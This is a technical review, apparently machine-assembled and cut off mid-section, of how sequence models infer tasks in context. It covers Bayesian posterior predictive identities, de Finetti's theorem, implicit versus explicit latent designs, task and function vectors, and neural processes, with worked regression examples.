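# Explicit and implicit task inference in sequence models: interpretability, control and generalisation

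## Two ways to infer a task from examples

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to perform a new task from a few examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a large language model that is given several English words with their French translations, and then one more English word, will usually translate the last word. Researchers first documented the ability systematically in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Much of the work on how this ability arises uses far smaller models, trained from scratch on artificial tasks simple enough that the best possible answer has a known formula.

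In these tasks, the model receives a context D of n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and a query x, and must predict its answer y. All the pairs share one hidden cause, the task latent z. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan et al., 2025) gives the example of objects moving on different planets. The laws of motion are the same everywhere and only the gravitational constant changes, so measurements from one planet form the context and that planet's constant is the latent. A model that predicts well on a new planet must extract the constant from the measurements in some form. It may estimate the constant in a separate step and then apply the estimate, or it may go directly from measurements to prediction, without any internal value identifiable as the constant.

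### The predictive identity

Suppose that the examples are independent of one another given z, and that the query alone carries no information about z. Then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | D) dz

The left-hand side is the posterior predictive distribution, the probability of each possible answer given the query and the context. Under the integral, p(y | x, z) is the prediction when the task z is known. It doesn't depend on the context because past examples add no information once z is known. The other factor, p(z | D), is the posterior, the plausibility of each candidate task given the context. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior p(z), the plausibility of the task before any examples arrive, times the probability that the task would have produced the observed answers. The integral averages the predictions of all candidate tasks, weighting each by its plausibility.

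The latent z appears only on the right-hand side, so a model can learn the left-hand side from contexts and answers alone, without ever receiving or producing a value of z. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes how this works for a transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. The experimenter draws a task from the prior, draws a sequence from that task, and trains the network to predict each next item under log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next item. With unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation, the trained network's prediction is the posterior predictive distribution for that prior. Real training meets none of those conditions, so a real network only approximates this distribution. If the penalty is squared error instead, the target is only the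 distribution's mean.

### De Finetti's theorem

The identity goes from a latent to predictions. A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti goes from predictions back to a latent. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves exactly as if someone had first picked a hidden distribution at random and then drawn each item from it independently. De Finetti proved this in 1929 for sequences of zeros and ones. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) restates the general version, in which the long-run frequencies of the items identify the hidden distribution that produced them. In regression, each item is an (x, y) pair.

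A forecaster can predict coin tosses with a counting rule that gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss after h heads in n tosses. The rule has no variable for the coin's bias. But the sequences it describes are exchangeable, so the theorem supplies a latent variable for them, which is a coin bias equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the rule gives 6/34, or about 0.18. A Bayesian who starts from that uniform prior and updates it on the same tosses gets a Beta(6, 28) posterior, whose mean is also 6/34. Someone who saw only the forecasts could not tell which of the two people made them.

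Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of this kind and then recovered the latent using only the model's generated output. They gave it 32 items containing 5 ones, had it continue the sequence many times, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. The shares closely followed Beta(6, 28). When they started from an empty prompt, the shares spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, matching the training prior. The network had no explicit variable for the bias, but its predictions implied a definite distribution over it. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains that the method works because the latent is a function of the entire infinite sequence, so all uncertainty about the latent is uncertainty about items not yet observed.

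The theorem has limits that matter for neural networks. It applies only to sequences that could go on forever. If both balls are drawn from an urn holding one red and one black, the two draws are exchangeable, but no hidden distribution makes them independent. The theorem also guarantees only that some latent exists, not that it is small, matches a quantity people have a name for, or sits in a particular place inside a network. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, since word order carries the syntax. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep de Finetti* that a document's mix of topics hardly depends on word order, so the theorem should still be a fair guide to that part of language. In their cleanest test, they trained a small transformer on artificial documents made of unordered words from five topics. In the easiest setting, a linear readout of its internal state identified a document's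 main topic 82.8% of the time, compared with 87% for a conventional topic model of the same form as the process that generated the documents.

Pretrained language models' predictions also change when the examples are shuffled, which cannot happen with an exact posterior predictive for exchangeable data. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept this and measure how far the predictions are from exact Bayesian ones. They gave two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, 256 coin-like observations and compared the next prediction with the exact Bayesian one. After a small correction that keeps every probability above zero, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. In a regression task with one input variable and 100 examples, the smaller model's expected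 next digit had a correlation of 0.988 with the Bayesian expectation. These models can therefore fairly be described as approximately, but not exactly, Bayesian on simple tasks.

### Implicit, explicit and parametric designs

Mittal and colleagues write any predictor of this kind as f(x, g(D)). The encoder g turns the context D into a representation of the task, and the prediction function f uses that representation to answer the query x. Designs differ in what f receives as input and in which parts are trainable.

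| Design | What the prediction function receives | Encoder | Prediction function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | the query and the whole context | none, or a fixed rule that picks a subset of examples | learned |
| Explicit | the query and the latent only | learned | learned |
| Parametric | the query and the latent only | learned | a fixed, known formula |

A standard transformer is an implicit model. Its attention layers let the query draw information directly from every example in the context, in proportions that the network computes as it runs. Prior-fitted networks, which are transformers trained on large numbers of synthetic datasets, are usually implicit too. In an explicit, or parametric, model, the query has no direct access to the examples. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino et al., 2024) uses one transformer to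 compress the context into a short fixed-size vector, the bottleneck, and gives a second network only this vector and the query. Neural processes, an older family of models, have the same structure. A parametric model of planetary motion would learn to estimate the gravitational constant and then put it into Newton's equations. Hypernetworks, which output the weights of another network, are also parametric when the design of that other network is fixed.

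An implicit model could in principle do everything an explicit one does, since f can learn to do what the encoder does. The reverse is not true, because the encoder never receives the query, so its output has to work for any query. An explicit model also has a training problem that the other two lack, because its encoder and prediction function depend on each other while both are still changing.

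### One regression, computed both ways

Suppose the task is a line through the origin, y = z·x plus noise. The slope z has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. The context contains two (x, y) pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the query is x = 3.

The explicit route computes the posterior over the slope, which for this model is again normal:

mean = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + 1) = (2 + 6) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 4/3

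variance = 1 / (Σxᵢ² + 1) = 1/6

The extra 1 in the denominator comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards zero; plain least squares would give 8/5. Multiplying the mean slope by the query gives a prediction of 4.

The dual, or kernel, route predicts with a weighted sum of the labels in the context, without computing a slope. The weights depend on the query and come from a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, which here is their product. The similarities among the context inputs form the matrix K = [[1, 2], [2, 4]], and the query's similarities to them are k = (3, 6). The standard formula kᵀ(K + I)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix, gives the label 2 a weight of 1/2 and the label 3 a weight of 1, so the prediction is 1/2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4.

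The two routes agree because they compute the same sum with the brackets in different places. The weight on label yᵢ is x·xᵢ/6, so the kernel route computes Σ(x·xᵢ/6)yᵢ, while the slope route computes x·(Σxᵢyᵢ/6). *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version, in which explicit adaptation of parameters and a linear form of in-context learning both reduce to kernel ridge regression, the method used above. The result requires squared loss, fixed features and a linear prediction head. With a nonlinear head, the fixed kernel no longer describes the model.

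Statisticians call a prediction parametric if it passes through a fixed number of parameters, and non-parametric if it keeps the examples and compares the query with them directly. The kernel route looks non-parametric but gives the parametric answer, so the form of a computation is a poor guide to how it will extrapolate. Extrapolation depends on the weights given to the examples' labels. A nearest-neighbour average also compares the query with the examples, but its weights are never negative and always sum to one, so with labels 2 and 3 it cannot exceed 3, however large the query is. The kernel weights, by contrast, sum to 1.5 at x = 3 and grow with the query. This difference is the source of the concern about transformers, because the usual attention operation also produces positive weights that sum to one. A single attention step that copies labels would have the same limit as the nearest-neighbour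 average, though a network with several layers need not.

A latent can also carry too little information. The posterior predictive distribution at x = 3 is normal with mean 4 and variance 2.5, of which 1 comes from noise and 1.5 from uncertainty about the slope. If the encoder passes on only the slope estimate, 4/3, the prediction function can recover the mean but not the variance of 1.5 from uncertainty about the slope. In this example, two numbers, Σxᵢyᵢ = 8 and Σxᵢ² = 5, determine the whole posterior, so a bottleneck of size two can preserve it.

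Point predictions hide such differences. In a regression with two input variables and a single observation, Aswadi and colleagues show that two different priors can lead to posteriors with the same mean, and so to the same point predictions. Yet at one query, the predictive distribution has one peak under the first posterior and two under the second. Matching point predictions are therefore weak evidence that two models have inferred the same thing about the task.

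Exact implicit and exact explicit inference agree on every query, so the designs can differ only in the errors that remain after learning. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use an identity that isolates those errors. Under squared loss, a model's expected error in predicting the noise-free answer is the posterior variance, which is the same for every model, plus the Bayes gap, which is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the exact Bayesian one. At x = 3 the posterior variance is 1.5, so no design can have a lower expected error. The exact Bayesian prediction there is 4, so a model that answers 3 adds a Bayes gap of (4 − 3)² = 1.

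Their work also suggests that both designs can close the gap. Their theorem bounds the gap for what they call a uniform-attention transformer, which averages one feature vector per example and passes the average and the query to a second network. This is an explicit model in this report's terms. Their experiments used the GPT-2 architecture, an implicit model. After enough training, its predictions closely matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regressions.

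### Three ways to leave the training distribution

All of this holds for tasks and queries like those in training. The designs are more likely to behave differently from each other when the tasks or queries are unlike those in training, and the same regression illustrates three ways this can happen.

Query shift occurs when query inputs are unusual relative to the training inputs, such as x = 9 when the training inputs came from N(0, 1). Mittal and colleagues (2024) created this shift by drawing queries with three times the training standard deviation. The shift does not impair exact inference. At x = 9, the posterior mean slope is still 4/3 and the prediction is 12, with a large posterior variance of 13.5. The predictive identity holds at every x, even where inputs are rare, so any additional error must be Bayes gap. Wakayama and Suzuki prove, under smoothness assumptions, that a shift in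 the inputs can change this gap at most in proportion to the size of the shift.

Combination shift requires a latent with more than one part, so we add an intercept: y = z₁x + z₂ plus noise. The training tasks have slope and intercept (1, 0), (2, 0) or (2, 1), equally often, and the test task is (1, 1), a new pairing of a slope and an intercept that both occur in training. The context (1, 2), (2, 3) lies exactly on the new line, whose value at x = 3 is 4. Exact inference under the training prior gives the new line zero probability, divides the probability among the three training lines and predicts about 5.03. More examples would not correct this, because a task with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability.

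Prior shift means that the tasks come from a different prior. If slopes in the earlier case of a line through the origin now follow N(2, 1) instead of N(0, 1), the correct posterior mean for the same two examples becomes (8 + 2)/6 = 5/3, and the correct prediction at x = 3 becomes 5. A model that has learned the old prior perfectly will still predict 4.

Under query shift, a model fails because it approximates exact inference poorly. Under the other two kinds of shift, exact inference with the training prior is itself wrong, and a model can do better only by departing from it or by obtaining a new prior.

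### Why opinions differed

The case for a separate latent starts from the limits of nearest-neighbour averaging. If transformers tend to compare queries with examples and blend the labels, they will do well near the training data and badly far from it, whereas an inferred slope works for any query. A bottleneck blocks the direct comparison, so according to this argument it should push training towards the real latent. It would also give people a single place to look for the inferred task and to change it. Mittal and colleagues expected the benefit to depend on the task, with explicit models doing better where the true latent is small and implicit ones doing better on data from a Gaussian process, a random smooth function that no short list of parameters can fully describe.

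The opposing case is that standard transformers may infer a task latent even though nothing in the training target requires a separate one. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained transformers to decide which of two hypotheses had produced the context. The models came close to computing the best possible summary statistic, up to a monotonic rescaling, and did not appear to rely on a fixed similarity rule. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found that small transformers represented individual training tasks as internal directions and combined them in a Bayesian way. Both studies used small models on synthetic problems, but their results undercut the premise that implicit models can only use shortcuts. Mittal and colleagues also found little difference in performance between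 implicit and explicit transformers of equal size.

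## How a standard transformer infers the task without a separate latent

A standard transformer has no component reserved for the task, so researchers studying how it adapts to its context have had to examine its ordinary parts. They have found several kinds of computation, only some of which build a compact representation of the task while computing the answer.

### Attention as a weighted average

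A transformer keeps a vector, the hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and each layer updates these vectors. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, the attention heads, which move information between positions. In a regression prompt, a head can compute a vector q(x) from the query and a vector k(xᵢ) from each example, and use their similarity to weight the labels:

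ŷ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q(x)·k(xᵢ)/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q(x)·k(xⱼ)/√d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. Statisticians know this rule as Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression, a smoothed form of the nearest-neighbour average.

For the two examples used earlier, (1, 2) and (2, 3), let q and k return the input unchanged. At x = 3 the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95 and the prediction is 2.95, while the exact Bayesian answer is 4. At x = 9 the prediction is 3.00 and the exact answer is 12. No quantity in the formula corresponds to the slope. Training fixes q and k, which are then the same for every line, so only the examples carry information about the current line. The average is still accurate when many examples lie close to the query, because nearby points on a line have similar labels. A network can therefore reach a low training loss without estimating a slope, which is why Mittal and colleagues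 call such solutions shortcuts.

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, apply the same kind of matching to sequences. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced one in a two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The first attention layer copies the preceding state into each position. The second layer finds the positions whose stored predecessor matches the current state and averages the states there. After the sequence A B A C A B A, the matches are B, C and B, so the network predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

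For a Markov chain, the task latent is the whole transition table, which has one row of probabilities for each state. An induction head estimates only the row for the current state and never builds the full table. It doesn't need the full table, because counting what followed the current state is the best strategy for chains the network has not seen before. Matching is therefore a good substitute for inference on Markov chains, although it is a poor one in linear regression.

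Chaudhry and Gadkari's hypothesis-testing experiments show that trained transformers can depart far from kernel averaging. Each model had to decide which of two clouds of points a new point came from. In the centre task, the clouds had different centres. In the spread task, they had the same centre but different spreads, so the useful statistic was the point's squared distance from the centre. The models' outputs correlated only weakly with a Nadaraya–Watson estimate. On the spread task, the models were 83.0% accurate, against 84.0% for an oracle given the true parameters, and their outputs ranked points almost exactly as the likelihood ratio does (how much more probable a point is under one cloud than under the other). On the centre task, they were 78.3% accurate, against the oracle's 84.6%. When Chaudhry and Gadkari moved the centres much further than in training, the correlation with the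 exact log-likelihood ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57, so the models had learned an approximation for this task that held mainly near the training data.

### Layers as steps of gradient descent

Removing the exponential and the normalisation from the attention formula leaves ŷ(x) = η Σᵢ (x·xᵢ)yᵢ, where η is a constant. The weights can now be negative, and their size grows in proportion to the query's. This linear attention is equivalent to one step of gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a model by repeated small corrections. For the loss ½Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)², the gradient at w = 0 is −Σxᵢyᵢ, so a step of size η from there gives a slope of w = ηΣxᵢyᵢ. Multiplying this slope by x gives the linear attention formula.

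Further layers can repeat the step on the remaining error. With η = 0.1, the two examples give a slope of 0.8 after one layer. The remaining errors on the labels are 1.2 and 1.4, so the second layer adds 0.1 × (1 × 1.2 + 2 × 1.4) = 0.4, for a slope of 1.2. The third layer brings the slope to 1.4, and with more layers it approaches 8/5, the least-squares slope. If each step also subtracts ηw, the limit is 4/3, which is the ridge regression answer and the exact posterior mean.

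Von Oswald, Akyürek and their colleagues showed in 2022 that suitably designed transformers can implement gradient-based learning. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) presents this result alongside the Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. Trained models can behave similarly. Also in 2022, Garg and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on regression prompts and found that their predictions were close to those of ordinary least squares, according to *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

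Training may not find every computation that a transformer can perform. For transformers with linear attention, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that weights performing a variant of gradient descent are critical points of the training loss, where its gradient is zero and training can stop. When inputs and labels are separate tokens, as in real prompts, the first layer in their analysis joins each input to its label and the remaining layers perform gradient descent. As the analysis predicts, networks trained on separate tokens performed worse in experiments than networks with the same number of layers trained on ready-made pairs, but better than networks with one layer fewer trained on such pairs. The proof does not cover language models, which use the exponential form of attention and have other nonlinear layers.

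A network of this kind may still not represent the slope, because it can use the kernel method and sum the terms (x·xᵢ)yᵢ directly. It would extrapolate as if it had a latent, but a researcher who searched its hidden states for a reusable value might not find one.

### Task vectors and function vectors

In language models, researchers did find something reusable. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, split the computation of ordinary pretrained models into an encoder and a prediction function. Their procedure for a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" has four steps:

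1. Replace the real query with a dummy, such as "Plum →", so that the vector cannot contain information about the real one.
2. Run the model on the examples and the dummy query, and save the hidden state of the last arrow at an intermediate layer. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and overwrite the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the saved vector.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the answer.

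Hendel and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest accuracy on separate development data. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of normal in-context learning. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

This shows that the later layers can work from the vector, but not that they do so when the examples are also available. To test this, Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. With examples of "next letter" and the vector for "to uppercase", the model mostly followed the vector rather than the examples, giving the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With examples of past tenses and the vector for "-ing" forms, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

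Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for the attention heads that carry information about the task. For each head, they averaged the output at the last token over many prompts of one task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, which do not show the task, and replaced one head's output with its average. They measured that head's causal effect by how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they kept the 10 of 448 heads with the largest average effect. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. They added this vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the network.

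| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures are averages over six tasks. They cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure the share of its ability that the vector restored. For GPT-J without examples, that share was a little over half. The vector also worked outside the prompt format. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector while GPT-J completed the phrase 'The word "x", means', the share of completions containing the antonym rose from 1.5% to 55.2%. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow and does not contain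 the answer itself.

### How the vectors form and what one vector cannot carry

Neither 2023 study established how a model combines several examples into one vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, mainly using Gemma-2-2B. To extract a function vector for each example, they blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only that example and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors was close to the full prompt's vector (mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925) and had most of its effect when inserted into a prompt without examples.

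Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous, for example compatible both with copying the input and with changing its letters. The function-vector heads gave more attention to the unambiguous examples, and the difference was larger when information could also pass between examples. Exact inference has a similar structure. The log posterior is a sum of one term per example plus a term for the prior, and an example that fits two tasks equally well does not help distinguish them.

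*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some of the heads whose outputs are summed into a function vector push the model away from the correct answer, even though the summed vector induces the task. It also reports that one head pushes toward the correct answer in one task and away from it in another. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors are often weak and mixed with information about the query in models trained from scratch, and proposes an extra training loss to separate the task vector from the query information. An explicit model avoids this mixing by design.

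Dong and colleagues identified a class of mappings that a single task vector fails to encode. They conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single example, a blend of the original examples. In their gradient-descent model, a single example yields a rank-one matrix, W = abᵀ. This matrix reduces an input x to one number, b·x, so its output always lies along a. Suppose W must turn x into y and also y into x. Both outputs lie along a, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice must return x, so c² = 1 and y must be x or −x.

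Task vectors are predicted to fail on two-way tasks, such as swapping the case of a letter, except for copying and something like negation. In Llama-7B with ten examples, the task vector scored 91% on lowercase to uppercase and 99% on the reverse, but only 55% when a prompt mixed both directions, where normal in-context learning scored 100%. On the mixed task, the vector usually produced the right letter but not reliably the right case. The exceptions also matched the prediction, with the vector scoring 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% for normal in-context learning.

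The limit probably comes from how the model forms and uses the vector, rather than from the vector's capacity. A vector with thousands of dimensions has room to encode "swap the case", and an explicit model could learn to do so. But the result shows that a transformer with its full context uses information that is missing from its task vector.

### Latent concepts in low-dimensional subspaces

A vector that makes a model translate French to English need not have any internal structure. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's representation of a latent has the same structure as the latent itself. They trained small two-layer transformers on pairs in which y = x + k, with a different offset k for each task, and averaged the second attention layer's output over many sequences with the same offset.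 The resulting task vectors lay almost exactly on a line, ordered by offset, with more than 99.9% of their variance along one direction. Vectors part-way between the two ends of the line made the model add intermediate offsets.

In a second task, the model predicted points on a circle whose radius was the latent. The task vectors followed a smooth curve, and two dimensions captured between 94% and 97% of their variance. Hong and colleagues plotted the curve using 24 radii spaced evenly across the range. These were not necessarily the training radii, yet the vectors still fell in order of radius. This is fairly strong evidence that the network represented the radius as a quantity rather than just memorising a label for each training task.

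In Gemma-2-27B, Hong and colleagues studied a different sort of latent, the country that links a city to its capital. They used a prompt that paired cities with capitals, as in "Sydney, Canberra", without naming the countries, and found that a small group of attention heads represented the country. They then copied these heads' output into the city prompt from a prompt that paired universities with calling codes. In at least 73% of cases, the capital of the copied country rose into the model's ten most likely answers, usually from a rank in the hundreds or thousands. The effect was weak with two examples and strong with twenty, and the 2-billion-parameter version of the model had only a faint form of the mechanism. The country changes with each query, so it is a step in the reasoning rather than the task latent z, which here is the rule "give the capital of the city's country".

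### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed a reason why training on text should teach a model to infer tasks. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model must infer what kind of document it is reading to predict the next words well. They call this hidden property a concept. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, which the model infers in the same way. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

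Xie and colleagues' theorem concerns an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models, random processes in which an unseen state determines each word. It assumes that the prompt makes it possible to tell the concepts apart. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the theorem does not show that a model performs Bayesian inference on any natural-language prompt. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on synthetic text from such a mixture. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, learned in context, so the ability does not depend on the transformer's attention layers. The models were sensitive to the order of the examples, as pretrained language models are.

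Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the Bayesian account into a test. If data are exchangeable, the forecast for the next item must equal the forecast for any later item, given the same observations:

p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

This is the martingale property. It implies that a model's average forecast should not change when the model generates some of the missing items itself and adds them to its context. The counting rule for coins has this property. One more toss changes its earlier forecast of 6/34 for heads to 7/35 if the toss is heads and 6/35 if it is tails. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the rule's original probabilities of heads and tails, is again 6/34.

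Falck and colleagues ran three experiments with synthetic data on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' forecasts could satisfy the martingale property over short continuations but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's should. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

This result is compatible with that of Chlon and colleagues, whose models came within a few hundredths of a bit of the exact forecast. Chlon and colleagues scored forecasts made after real observations, whereas Falck and colleagues fed models their own output, so small errors at each step could add up to drift over a hundred steps.

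The martingale test also rules out less than that conclusion suggests. A Bayesian whose prior allows the source to change over time would fail it too, because they would have reason to forecast the hundredth item differently from the next one. A model trained on text, where order matters, could well have such a prior. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) accordingly treats exchangeable sequences as a special case of a wider class in which the hidden process can have memory. The failures do exclude the simplest version of the account, in which a language model treats its examples as independent given one fixed task latent.

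A model can also predict a task's outputs more accurately than it can state the task's rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule about attributes with low, medium or high values. They checked that the examples left only one possible rule. The models' direct predictions were right 67–83% of the time, but the rules they wrote down gave the right answer only 50–63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The written rules typically included about seven of the seven or eight attributes, and no model listed exactly the relevant ones. The prediction scores are also evidence against exact inference over these rules, which would have answered every query correctly.

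A network may use a quantity that it cannot put into words, so this does not show that the models lack an internal latent. A model can also state a rule without being able to use it. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to state rules, it stated 96% of new rules correctly, but its direct predictions fell to chance. Training on both tasks raised the two scores to 97% and 98%.

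### When a latent forms

The clearest evidence on what decides between a latent and direct matching comes from Gibson and colleagues, who trained their two-layer transformer on different numbers of Markov chains. With few chains, the network did not settle on an induction head. Instead, its early components turned each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, its second attention layer averaged these vectors over the sequence, and its last component ψ combined the average φ with the current state:

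φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

Training produced this explicit model in an architecture that did not require one. When Gibson and colleagues replaced φ with the average from another chain's sequence, the predictions followed that chain's transition table. A linear readout indicated that φ represented the posterior over the training chains.

With more than about 94 chains, the network formed an induction head instead. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, the induction head was temporary, and with enough further training the network memorised the chains and went back to a task vector. The lower threshold depended on which circuit learned faster. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and supplying the chain's identity during training, which speeds up memorisation, raised it tenfold. The same architecture trained on the same kind of task can therefore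 end up with or without a latent, depending on how varied the training tasks are and how training proceeds.

In this experiment, the network with a clean latent failed on new chains because its latent could only identify chains already stored in the weights. The network that handled new chains had no vector for the chain as a whole. The case for explicit models would suggest the opposite, though this result need not hold for every task. An offset or a radius is a single number, and Hong and colleagues' networks represented it on a smooth scale. By contrast, a transition table with ten states has 90 free parameters, and each prediction needs only one row of it.

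An implicit model thus often has a latent, in the sense that researchers can extract a vector from one prompt, move it to another and change the task the model performs. This works best when the task is one of a limited set or varies along one or two dimensions. It works less well for two-way mappings, and it may not work at all where each query needs only a small part of the latent. Even where a vector exists, the model can still use the examples directly when it answers the query, so the vector may not contain everything the model has inferred.

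## How an explicit latent is built and trained

In an explicit model, the latent has a fixed location between the encoder and the prediction function. Neural processes, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2018, set the pattern for such models, and much of the later work is aimed at fixing their faults.

### The conditional neural process

Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, described the simplest member of the family. It answers a query in three steps:

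1. rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ) for each example
2. r = (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n
3. (μ, σ²) = g(x, r) for each query x

The network h turns each example into a vector, which had 128 numbers in the curve-fitting experiments. The average of these vectors, r, is the bottleneck and doesn't depend on the order of the examples. The network g then outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the answer. The latent is deterministic, since the same examples always produce the same r.

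For the earlier regression through the origin, h(x, y) = (xy, x²) would be a nearly ideal encoder. It maps the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) to (2, 1) and (6, 4). These average to (4, 2.5), whose ratio is the least-squares slope, 8/5. The exact posterior also depends on the number of examples, which the average discards. Repeating both examples leaves r unchanged, although the posterior mean should rise from 4/3 to 16/11 and the variance should fall from 1/6 to 1/11. Adding the vectors instead of averaging them would preserve this information.

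Each training step draws a function from the training distribution, takes a random number N of its points as the context, and adjusts h and g together to reduce

L = −E[ Σᵢ log N(yᵢ; μᵢ, σᵢ²) ], with (μᵢ, σᵢ²) = g(xᵢ, r_N)

Here r_N is the average over the N context points, and the sum covers all points, including those in the context. The loss does not include the true latent. Because N varies, the network has to learn to give wide distributions when it has few examples and narrow ones when it has many.

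The loss scores each query separately, so the model doesn't learn how the answers to different queries depend on each other. On any line through the origin, the value at x = 6 is twice the value at x = 3. But samples from a conditional neural process at these two inputs may lie on different lines.

### A random latent and its lower bound

Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, solved this problem with a random latent. Their encoder uses r to set the mean and variance of a normal distribution q(z | D). A single sample of z serves every query, so all the answers come from one function, and a second sample gives a second function. The model's prediction has the same form as the predictive identity, with q in place of the exact posterior:

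p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, z) q(z | D) dz

The prediction function inside the integral is a neural network, so the integral has no closed form. Training therefore maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound, often shortened to ELBO. For a set of target points T, it is

E[ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) ] − KL( q(z | D, T) ‖ q(z | D) )

where the sum runs over the targets and the expectation is over z drawn from q(z | D, T). This distribution comes from running the same encoder on the context and the targets together, which is possible only in training, when the target labels are available. The first term measures how well the prediction function reproduces those labels from z. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. It penalises the encoder for putting information into z that the context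 alone could not have supplied. Without this penalty, the encoder could pass the target labels to the prediction function through z, and the model would fail in use, when those labels are missing.

We can compute the bound by hand for the regression through the origin. Let (1, 2) be the context and (2, 3) the target. The exact posterior for the slope is N(1, 1/2) given the context and N(4/3, 1/6) given both points. With these as the two q distributions, the first term is −1.308 and the KL divergence is 0.327, so the bound is −1.635, which equals the exact log probability of the target label. Any other distribution for q(z | D, T) would lower the bound.

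This calculation used the exact posterior given the context, which is unavailable when the prediction function is a neural network. Garnelo and colleagues replaced it with the encoder's q(z | D). As *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes* (2020) points out, the objective is then no longer a valid lower bound for the original Bayesian model. An encoder that placed z almost exactly at 1.5 in both cases would have a KL divergence of zero and a score of about −0.92, well above the true log probability of −1.635. The objective is still a bound on the probability the network itself gives the targets, so training still improves predictions. But the encoder's distributions for different contexts need not all follow from one prior, so q(z | D) may not be a true posterior.

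### Why averaging loses detail

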